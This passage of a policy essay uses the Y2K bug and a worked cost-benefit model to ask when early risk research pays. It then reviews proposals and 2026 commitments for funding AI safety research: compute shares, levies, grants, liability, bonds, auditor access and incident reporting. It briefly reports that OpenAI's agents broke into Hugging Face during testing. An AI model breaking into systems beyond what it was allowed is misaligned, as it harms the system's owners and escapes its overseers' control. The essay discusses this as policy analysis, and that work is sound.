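These criticisms apply mainly to bans, mass vaccination and other large interventions. Hansen and Tickner do not count a decision to study a risk as regulation. Studying a harmless product wastes the money spent on the study, but that is usually much less than the cost of acting on a false alarm.

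### The millennium bug

Sometimes nobody can tell whether a warning was a false alarm or a success. Programmers in the 1950s and 1960s saved expensive memory by storing years as two digits. They expected newer systems to replace theirs long before 2000, according to *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem*, by a special committee of the US Senate. Many of the old systems remained in use, and a computer that read "00" as 1900 might miscalculate or stop working.

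Slate's *Was Y2K a waste* puts American spending on the Y2K bug at about $100 billion and worldwide spending at $300 billion to $500 billion. Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000. A US spy satellite was out of action for a few days, according to The Irish Times' *An epic global disaster that failed to materialise*, but most failures were trivial. The economist John Quiggin recalls in *Y2K* that "everyone claimed victory". The Senate committee gave its final report, *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), the subtitle "Crisis Averted", and people who had predicted a non-event said that they had been right too.

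The best evidence that much of the Y2K spending was wasted comes from places that did little to prepare. Experts had expected dire results outside the English-speaking world, and governments advised travellers to avoid countries such as Italy and Russia, but those countries had few problems. Quiggin (2005) concludes in *The Y2K scare* that most of the spending was "unproductive or, at least, misdirected".

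This comparison is less clear than it looks. Computer Weekly's *Was Y2K a costly non-event?* explains that Italian businesses and government departments spent billions, and that the £1.6 million sceptics cited as the Italian government's total spending only ran a coordination office. The CFO's *Y2K aftermath* (2000) adds that countries which started early helped the others, and that smaller organizations had simpler systems and could write invoices by hand while they fixed a fault. The forecasts were still too gloomy. *Why The Century Date Change Occurred So Smoothly* (2017) describes a conference where participants were surprised by how few disruptions there had been. They suggested, among other explanations, that fewer of the chips built into machines were vulnerable than people had feared.

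Stephen Horn, who chaired a congressional subcommittee on Y2K, defended the $8 billion or more that federal agencies had spent on it. Computerworld's *U.S. Congress Backs Federal Efforts on Y2K* (2000) reports his argument that private companies had also spent heavily, and that their boards would never have let them waste hundreds of millions of dollars. But company directors had heard the same forecasts as everyone else and had reason to fear lawsuits. Kamin and Rachlinski's experiment suggests that a jury would have judged them harshly if a computer they had left unfixed had failed. A director in that position may sensibly spend more than the risk itself justifies.

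The Y2K bug was probably a real fault whose threat was exaggerated. Companies could have learned more about how much of the threat was real by leaving a few unimportant systems unrepaired and counting the failures, or by setting a spare machine's clock to the last minutes of 1999 and seeing what broke. Such tests cost little and show which systems need expensive repairs.

### What an early study is worth

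An example shows when a study is worth its cost. Suppose a new product has a 5% chance of being dangerous, in which case it would do $10 billion of damage. Mitigation, such as a redesign, would cost $500 million and prevent 80% of the damage.

If nobody studies the product, doing nothing has an expected cost of 5% of $10 billion, or $500 million. Mitigating the harm has an expected cost of $500 million plus 5% of the remaining $2 billion of damage, or $600 million. Doing nothing is the better choice, even though it will look terrible if the product turns out to be dangerous.

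Now suppose that a $20 million study would flag a dangerous product 60% of the time and wrongly flag a harmless one 10% of the time. The four possible results have these probabilities:

| | Study flags a hazard | Study finds nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Product is dangerous | 3% | 2% |
| Product is harmless | 9.5% | 85.5% |

The study flags a hazard 12.5% of the time (3% correctly and 9.5% falsely). A flagged product therefore has a 24% chance (3/12.5) of being dangerous, and spending $500 million on mitigation is worthwhile because it prevents an expected $1.92 billion of damage. If the study finds nothing, the chance of danger falls to about 2.3%, and not mitigating remains the better choice.

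The expected total, in millions of dollars, is therefore:

- 20 for the study
- 62.5 for mitigation (12.5% of 500)
- 60 for damage that mitigation fails to prevent (3% of 2,000)
- 200 for damage from hazards the study misses (2% of 10,000)

That comes to $342.5 million, compared with $500 million without the study, a net gain of $157.5 million.

The gain depends on the initial probability of danger, *p*. Doing nothing is the best choice without a study as long as *p* is below 6.25%. In that range, acting on the study's result yields a net gain, in millions of dollars, of:

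8,000 × 0.6*p* − 500 × [0.6*p* + 0.1(1 − *p*)] − 20 = 4,550*p* − 70

The study breaks even when *p* is about 1.5%. Above 6.25%, mitigation would be worthwhile even without a study, so the study is mainly useful for avoiding unnecessary mitigation. Above about 12.5%, the study costs more than it is worth, and society should mitigate without it, since calling for more research would only delay action.

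In the 5% case, the study saves money on average even though most of its alarms are false. About three out of four flagged products are harmless (9.5/12.5), and people would spend $500 million on each of them unnecessarily. A few false alarms are therefore poor evidence that a society studies too many harms or responds to too many warnings.

### Why the firm would not pay

Suppose the firm selling the product pays for 5% of the damage and all of the mitigation. A dangerous product would cost the firm $500 million, and mitigation would save it $400 million (80%) of that. Since mitigation costs $500 million, the firm would not act even if it knew for certain that the product was dangerous. No result could change its decision, so the study is worth nothing to the firm.

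This obstacle is more basic than the underinvestment economists expect in research generally, because the firm would ignore the study even if someone else paid for it and the result did not reduce its sales. Making the firm liable for more of the damage would help. It would act on a flagged hazard if it bore more than about 26% of the damage, and would also pay for the study if its share reached about 34%.

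A public funder can pay for the study instead, but in this example the study has value only if it leads to mitigation, so somebody needs the power to act on the result. The Surgeon General could not ban leaded petrol in 1925, so even excellent research on it would have needed a state government, a court or public pressure to have any effect.

### What the model leaves out

Research results often arrive late, when companies may already have sold millions of products and some of the damage may be irreversible. If mitigation could prevent only 27.5% of the damage by the time a study finished, the gain from doing it would disappear. Delay is a serious problem for slow harms, because a study that follows workers for twenty years may finish after most of the exposure has happened.

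The calculation also depends on everybody interpreting the findings correctly. A clean result lowers the chance of danger from 5% to 2.3%, but a company may advertise it as proof of safety. If that doubled the product's use, and therefore the damage from any hazard the study had missed, the expected total would rise to $542.5 million. Society would be worse off than without the study, unless the benefits of the extra sales made up for the difference. The Bureau of Mines' animal tests, which reassured the public about leaded petrol on thin evidence, show that this risk is real. In computer security, publishing a flaw can also help attackers before users have repaired it.

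Funders have to choose among many warnings. Suppose a hundred products each have a 1% chance of being dangerous, with the same costs as before. Even if a study flagged a product, it would still be too unlikely to be dangerous to justify spending $500 million on mitigation. Studying all hundred would therefore waste $2 billion, even though on average one of them is dangerous. It would be better to start with much cheaper tests, or to wait for evidence that makes some warnings more plausible than others.

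The hardest problem is that it may be impossible to estimate the probability of the harm. A funder does not need an exact figure, since the study in this example is worth funding at any probability between about 1.5% and 12.5%. But this range helps little when informed people disagree by a factor of a thousand, as they do about extinction from AI. The historical record cannot settle the matter either, because nobody has followed a complete set of warnings from the day experts made them to see how many were right. The "Late lessons" volumes mostly contain warnings that came true, while Hansen and Tickner's 88 cases come from people looking for false alarms. A full count should include failed forecasts, such as the predicted deepfake disaster in the 2024 elections, as well as successful warnings, such as the one about the ozone layer.

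## Proposals for funding AI risk research before damage occurs

An early study of a technology's harms needs money, a willing researcher, access to the product and somebody with the power to act on the result. Most proposals for AI supply only one of these. Larger grants, for example, do not help a researcher who cannot examine the model.

### Fixed shares of AI budgets

Reserving money in advance addresses the most obvious cause of neglect, a shortage of funds. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023) called on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least one-third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. The paper, which had 25 authors and appeared in *Science* in May 2024, gave no calculation for the one-third figure but argued that being unprepared would be far worse than preparing too early.

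Requiring a company to devote a third of its research computing power to safety might slow it less than it seems. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) describes a laboratory that uses 50% of its computing power for capability research, 5% for safety research and 45% to serve customers. Applying the one-third rule to the 55% used for research would raise safety's share to 18.3% and leave 36.7% for capability research. Gan assumes that the pace of capability research is proportional to the square root of its computing power, so it would run at √(36.7/50), or about 86%, of its former speed. Because the laboratory's computing power also doubles every six months, a final milestone that would have taken 18 months to reach would take just under 20.

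The extra computing power could also come from customers. In one of Gan's calculations, customers give up 11.5% of their services over the 18 months, and the laboratory concentrates its safety work in the early months because what it learns then makes everything afterward safer. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the starting risk is lower. Gan assumed those starting risks, so the results are illustrations, not forecasts. Slowing capability research requires less sacrifice than cutting customers' services when that research already uses most of the computing power. This may be the usual situation, since one leading company's 2026 accounts show that at least 73% of its computing costs went to uses other than serving paying customers.

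Congress protected the genome programme's share by law, but nothing protected the computing power that OpenAI promised its Superalignment team. Companies can, however, meet a legal minimum by relabelling work. The work that Bengio and colleagues would count towards the minimum includes robustness, interpretability and reducing bias, much of which a company that sells a chatbot would do anyway. Gan notes that cloud providers can see whether a customer is training or running a model, but that it is harder to tell safety research from capability research. Publishing every project with its cost, as Maynard proposed for nanotechnology, would at least let outsiders challenge the labels.

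### Levies paid to independent funders

The company still chooses the questions under a fixed share. A levy would take money from developers and give it to a separate body that decides what to study, so companies would pay for research even if they didn't want the answers. The economist Charles Jones asked in 2025 whether a tax on GPUs, the chips that train AI models, should pay for safety research.

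Private investment in AI was $344.7 billion in 2025. A 1% levy on it would have raised about $3.4 billion, more than six times what charities gave to AI safety that year, and a 0.1% levy would have raised about $345 million.

The Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution, is a precedent from the car industry. American taxpayers and vehicle manufacturers have jointly funded it since 1980, and it chooses and supervises its own research. Kehoe's laboratory also studied exhaust with industry money, but its funders could decide whether to renew their funding.

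Developers would object that the levy would force them to raise prices or move abroad. Neither seems likely at 0.1%, although a levy large enough to match the one-third proposal could lead to either. A more serious problem is that the levy would bring in less when investment fell, which is when a struggling company has most reason to skimp on testing. The funder could save part of its income in good years to cover the shortfall.

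### Public institutes and grants

Britain's AI Security Institute is an example of what a public funder can do without a levy. Its Alignment Project began in July 2025 with just over £15 million from several governments, companies and charities, and later grew to £27 million. The institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute invited 101 full proposals and funded 60, or about 7.5% of applicants. If the 60 projects share the whole £27 million, they will receive an average of £450,000 each. The money has attracted people from outside computer science, including economists at Yale and MIT who study how rules and incentives could help control AI systems.

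The institute also makes smaller grants. AI Security Institute's *Grants* describes a Challenge Fund that opened in March 2025 and offers £50,000 to £200,000 per project. Applicants should propose research that would not otherwise happen. This is a sensible way to discourage them from relabelling work they already planned, though only they really know whether the research would have happened anyway.

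Continuity of funding is a problem. When the AI Security Institute announced the 60 winners in February 2026, it said that a second round would open that summer. The institute now says in *The Alignment Project* that a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, although it expects to offer other academic grants. The genome programme, by contrast, had a legal minimum for its funding, which let it train people who expected the money to still be there when they finished.

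Public funders also follow their own missions, as DARPA did when it concentrated on propaganda. An institute with "Security" in its name may prefer to fund research on cyber attacks and weapons over research on slower or less dramatic harms. The best protection against this is to have several funders with different missions, so that researchers rejected by one can apply to another.

### Liability, insurance and assurance bonds

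Grants give a company no reason to use the findings. A firm that bears little of the damage will ignore even a clear result, as in the earlier example of a $20 million study. Making developers pay for more of the damage therefore gives them a reason to seek out research and act on it.

Bengio and colleagues want the law to hold developers responsible for harms they could reasonably have foreseen and prevented, including the foreseeable harms of releasing a powerful system whose behaviour nobody can predict. If the law left out those harms, a company could protect itself by running no tests. Meta employees alleged something similar when they said lawyers had advised researchers not to collect sensitive data. Courts could discourage this by considering what a competent test would have found as well as what the company knew.

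Liability works badly for slow, scattered harms. No parent in 1950 could have shown that leaded petrol from a particular company had lowered a child's IQ. Liability also fails when the damage exceeds everything the company owns, and it is useless against extinction.

Compulsory insurance would help with damage that a company could not afford. Suppose a model has a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing $10 billion of damage. The insurer has to charge at least $10 million a year to cover the expected loss. A study showing that a new safeguard halves the risk would justify a reduction of $5 million a year, so the developer would have a reason to fund the study. Insurers have no long record of AI accidents to base such figures on, and they may guess or refuse. They could start with smaller harms, such as break-ins by AI agents, for which some evidence exists. Catastrophes would remain hard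 to insure. American nuclear operators must carry insurance, but since 1957 a federal law has limited their total liability because private insurers would not cover the worst accidents.

An assurance bond is a deposit that a company makes before it does something risky and gets back if it prevents or repairs the damage. American law has required coal companies to post such bonds since 1977, which they recover after restoring the land they mined. An AI developer could make a similar deposit before releasing a powerful model. If it deposited $1 billion that could otherwise earn 5% a year, it would lose $50 million in earnings each year. If it could use a $20 million study to persuade the regulator to return the deposit two years early, it would save $100 million, for a net gain of $80 million even if it expected no lawsuits.

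A company would want a study that got its deposit back, so the regulator would have to choose the researchers. Small developers might be unable to afford a deposit, but the regulator could set the amount according to the model's abilities or number of users. Deciding when to return the money is harder. If Ethyl had posted a five-year bond on leaded petrol in 1925, it would have got the money back long before anyone measured the harm to children. It would have been better to hold the bond until someone completed the follow-up study that the 1926 committee requested.

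For the most advanced systems, Bengio and colleagues would put the whole burden of proof on the developer, who would have to present a "safety case", a structured argument with evidence that its plans keep the risks within acceptable limits. Makers of aircraft and medical devices already do this. Critics can object that this requires science that cannot yet be done. Bengio and colleagues concede that present tests can reveal a dangerous ability but cannot reliably rule one out, so a strict rule might amount to a ban. They answer that safety is easier to show when a system's abilities are limited. Most developers would then have little to prove, but a company building the most advanced systems might have to wait until the methods improved. Whether that delay is acceptable depends on how dangerous one thinks the next model could be.

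### Access to models, computing power and incident records

Outside researchers often have funding and a research question but lack access to the AI models they need to study. Bengio and colleagues think regulators should require developers to give external auditors "white-box" access, which would let them examine a model's internal workings as well as its answers. They also think auditors should be able to train the model further to see what abilities emerge, and they call for compulsory incident reports and protection for whistleblowers.

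Auditors check whether a company meets a standard, so giving them access would not necessarily help academics who want to know whether the standard makes sense. A legal right to apply for access, with a deadline for the answer and reasons for any refusal, would have helped Cohen with his virus experiments and Shanklin with his ozone readings.

Researchers also need protection from the companies whose models they test. Someone who tries to make a commercial model misbehave may violate its terms of use and lose their account, or face a legal claim for unauthorized access. A "safe harbour" law would protect researchers who followed agreed rules, such as giving the company time to repair a flaw before publishing it. Britain plans a narrow version that would let designated bodies test whether models can produce child abuse imagery.

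The main danger of wider access is that it could help thieves copy a model or show attackers how to defeat its safeguards. Researchers can avoid much of this risk by working on the developer's premises, or by sending in their software and receiving only the results, as Raza suggested for intimate images. A public institute could also host the research. Britain's institute has recruited more than 100 technical staff and says it has priority access to the leading models.

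Companies can share incident records more easily than models. An AI equivalent of the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures list could show which failures recur across companies. Developers will hesitate to report failures that could embarrass them or lead to lawsuits, so reporting would probably have to be compulsory, with some details kept confidential. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* supports stronger public bodies that evaluate models before release and help with independent assessments. But until a law requires disclosure, OpenAI and its competitors decide how much outsiders see.

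Computing power is easier to provide. DIGIT reported that the Alignment Project would offer researchers up to £5 million in cloud computing credits. A university team can use credits to run larger experiments on models it can download, but not to learn how a company trained a secret model.

### Making careful work count for a career

AI safety is no longer a strange subject for machine-learning researchers, but they still get little credit for long-term monitoring, repeating experiments or finding no harm. Efforts to make risk research more prestigious should focus on these kinds of work.

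A conference can create a track for careful measurement, with reviewers who do not expect a new method. Hiring committees may treat papers in that track as second-class, much as some geneticists were indifferent to research on the ethics of their field. Printing the papers in the same proceedings as all the others would reduce that risk but not remove it.

Permanent posts would better support long-term work, because a researcher on a three-year contract cannot wait for late recognition. The genome programme trained many researchers, but they also needed jobs to move into. A university or public institute could employ staff to test each new generation of models in the same way, and judge the staff on the quality of their records. Observers at the Halley station in Antarctica found the ozone hole by repeating the same measurements year after year.

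Bengio and colleagues suggest prizes and advance market commitments, which are promises to buy a product if someone develops one that meets a stated standard. The funder pays only for success, so it does not have to guess which team will succeed. Both methods favour people who can afford to work unpaid until then, and both need a target that judges can check. For AI, organizers could hide a flaw in a model, as Karger and Schell did in the Multics operating system, and reward whoever found it.

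Funders could also reserve money for replicating studies, including the most influential tests of dangerous behaviour, since companies may already be relying on those tests to decide whether to release a model. Journals could accept a study based on its design, before anyone knows the result, so that a researcher who found no harm would still have a publication.

Benchmarks can direct a whole field towards the wrong harm, as they did with deepfakes. Funders could pay for new benchmarks that use reports from hotlines, hospitals, police and AI companies, and replace the test material regularly as the harms change. Each benchmark should include a check like Ren's for whether scores improve automatically as models become more capable. Some should test specific early warnings, so that the field also studies harms that have not happened yet. For example, in 2023 Bengio and colleagues listed breaking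 into computer systems among the abilities auditors should look for, almost three years before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

### Money promised by December 2026

Much of the money that companies and governments announced in 2026 was for something other than research on AI risks.

The OpenAI Foundation, the charity connected to the company, made the largest general funding promise. Taylor, in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*, expects it to spend at least $1 billion in a year on medicine, jobs, community programmes and what it calls AI resilience. It has committed $25 billion over a longer period to medicine and AI resilience combined. Zaremba, in *Resilience in the age of AI*, says the foundation was finalizing more than $130 million in resilience grants, covering biological threats, cyber defence, the effects of AI on young people and model safety. The foundation had not said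 how it would divide the money among these four areas, but an even split would give model safety about $33 million. Its earlier grants had other aims, including $40.5 million for community organizations that teach people about AI, support civic life or widen economic opportunity (Fortune, 2026).

OpenAI offered far more help with security products than with research. In September it committed $1 billion to subsidizing its cyber defence models, training and support for people who protect essential services, according to its *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*. In November it gave $2 million for research on AI and children, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI pledges $2 million for research on AI and child safety*. The defence programme may prevent more damage in the short run, but much of the $1 billion is a discount on OpenAI's own products.

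Britain's October package was also mostly about defence. Reuters' *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (2026) put the total at around £600 million, including £100 million for a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats and £65 million for countermeasures against pathogens. OpenAI and Anthropic offered the biological programme up to £200 million in credits for using their models. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports another £120 million for the AI Security Institute, which funds research and also tests models.

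| Source and date | Sum | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving, 2025 | About $400 million | Mainly AI safety research and organizations |
| Alignment Project, 2025–26 | £27 million | Research grants |
| OpenAI, November 2026 | $2 million | Research on AI and children |
| OpenAI Foundation, 2026 | More than $130 million | Four subjects, including model safety |
| AI Security Institute, October 2026 | £120 million | Testing and research |
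| Nvidia, October 2026 | $250 million over five years | Computing power for British safety researchers |
| British biological programme, October 2026 | £165 million | Detection and countermeasures |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | $1 billion | Cyber defence products, training and support |
| White House accord, September 2026 | No sum | Compliance by the companies that signed |

The White House accord is the clearest example of spending on compliance. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) describe it in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* as a set of voluntary commitments that President Trump published on 29 September. Basu (2026) summarizes the terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

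On 3 December, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX each agreed to form an internal safety team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. They also agreed to announce by then how and when they will introduce technical controls, which should keep models from accessing computer systems in unexpected ways, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and each company will "aim" to have an independent committee of its board review compliance by the same date. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering making the commitments legally binding.

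Auditors could have prompted OpenAI to run its existing monitors on the tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in, which would have been very valuable and required no new science. But auditors can only apply tests that exist, and the accord reserves no money for inventing better ones. The companies also choose and pay their auditors, so outsiders have reason to doubt a clean report, as they did with the Bureau of Mines' study of leaded petrol.

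### Research on the wrong systems

Early research may concern machines that nobody ends up building. The philosophers and mathematicians who studied AI risk before 2015, for example, could not draw on experiments with today's language models. A funder might reasonably prefer to wait until it knows what the dangerous systems look like. Gan's case for early spending would be much weaker if each new type of model made the old findings obsolete.

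Some early work remains useful after the technology changes. The argument against patching that James Anderson's panel made in 1972 still held for the far larger programs of 2001. Baseline measurements, such as the early ozone readings from Halley, are even more valuable because nobody can collect them later.

A funder who is unsure what future AI will look like should favour consistent records of how models behave, training for researchers, and general testing methods. It can postpone expensive studies of a particular design until companies seem likely to use it. Waiting for certainty about everything would run into Collingridge's dilemma, because by the time a technology's harms are clear, the technology is often hard to change.

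### Safety research that speeds up AI

A safety finding can also make AI more capable. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, helped turn language models into products people wanted, which attracted money for larger models. If safety research speeds up the development of dangerous systems, funding it could increase the risk it was meant to reduce.

Whether safety research that also advances capabilities reduces risk overall depends on how much it lowers risk directly and how much sooner it brings dangerous systems. Suppose that each extra month before a dangerous system arrives allows other researchers to lower its risk by 2%. A method that directly lowers the risk by 10% is then worth having unless it brings the system forward by more than about five months (0.98⁵ ≈ 0.90). Nobody can measure either number well, but the example shows that the larger the safety gain, the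 more acceleration it can justify. Gan finds that committing a fixed share of computing power to safety has little downside even before anyone knows how well the research will work, but this holds only if the research does not also advance capabilities.

Defenders add that companies would have found the commercially useful methods anyway, perhaps a little later. That is probably true of techniques that make a chatbot more pleasant, which is a reason for charities not to fund them. Public and charitable funders do better to support less commercial research, such as monitoring, tests for deception and ways to contain a system that is trying to cause harm. Even this research can help developers indirectly, because a company that can contain a more powerful model may feel safe enough to build one.

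It sometimes makes sense to keep sensitive results secret, for instance when they include working instructions for an attack, but a general policy of secrecy would repeat the mistake officials made with Ware's report.

### Keeping industry money from shaping the results

Companies help fund several of the programmes above. OpenAI provided £5.6 million of the Alignment Project's £27 million, about 21%, and Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business also support it. The record of sponsored drug trials gives good reason to worry about company funding.

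Contracts can prevent the most direct interference by funders. In OpenAI's programme on AI and children, the research teams keep control of their conclusions and publish negative or inconclusive findings. Ethyl's agreement with the Bureau of Mines gave such control to the company. But publication clauses do not prevent industrial selection, because a company can still choose whom to fund.

Pooling the companies' money helps, provided they do not choose the projects. A levy would be better because a company could not withdraw its contribution after an unwelcome finding. Charities are not fully independent either. Stan pointed out that their income depends partly on the value of AI companies. Refusing all such money would leave many questions unstudied, so it is more practical to publish every financial tie and ensure that some researchers in each subject have none. A funder could check each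 year that there are such researchers, using a count like the one Bak-Coleman and West's team made for social media.

### More money than able researchers

Charities gave roughly $500,000 in 2025 for each of the estimated 1,100 people in organizations devoted to AI safety. The $1.8 billion expected for 2026 would be about $1.6 million per person if the workforce had not grown. Computing power is expensive, the workforce has presumably grown, and many safety researchers work outside these organizations, but money still seems to be increasing faster than people. Funders in a hurry may pay for weak projects or bid up the salaries of the same few experts.

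The Alignment Project's applications suggest that good proposals are scarce, but that more exist than were funded. Its assessors thought only 101 of more than 800 proposals deserved a full application. Funding the 41 of those that were turned down, at the average of £450,000 each, would have cost about £18 million more. The institute could therefore have spent more, but probably not ten times as much at the same standard. Suddenly requiring companies to devote a third of their research to safety would run into the same shortage on a larger scale. A company with 3,000 researchers would need 1,000 of them on safety, while all the dedicated safety organizations together had an estimated 600 people in full-time technical work in 2025.

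Companies could move some of their staff, who already know how the models work, to risk research. A budget that rose over five or ten years would give universities time to train people and create posts for them. In the meantime, funders can spend on things that able researchers lack, such as shared computing power, engineers who maintain test systems, and lawyers who negotiate access to a company's data, and save the rest. Charities can save money easily, but many government agencies lose what they have not spent by the end of the year, which pushes them to approve whatever proposals they have.
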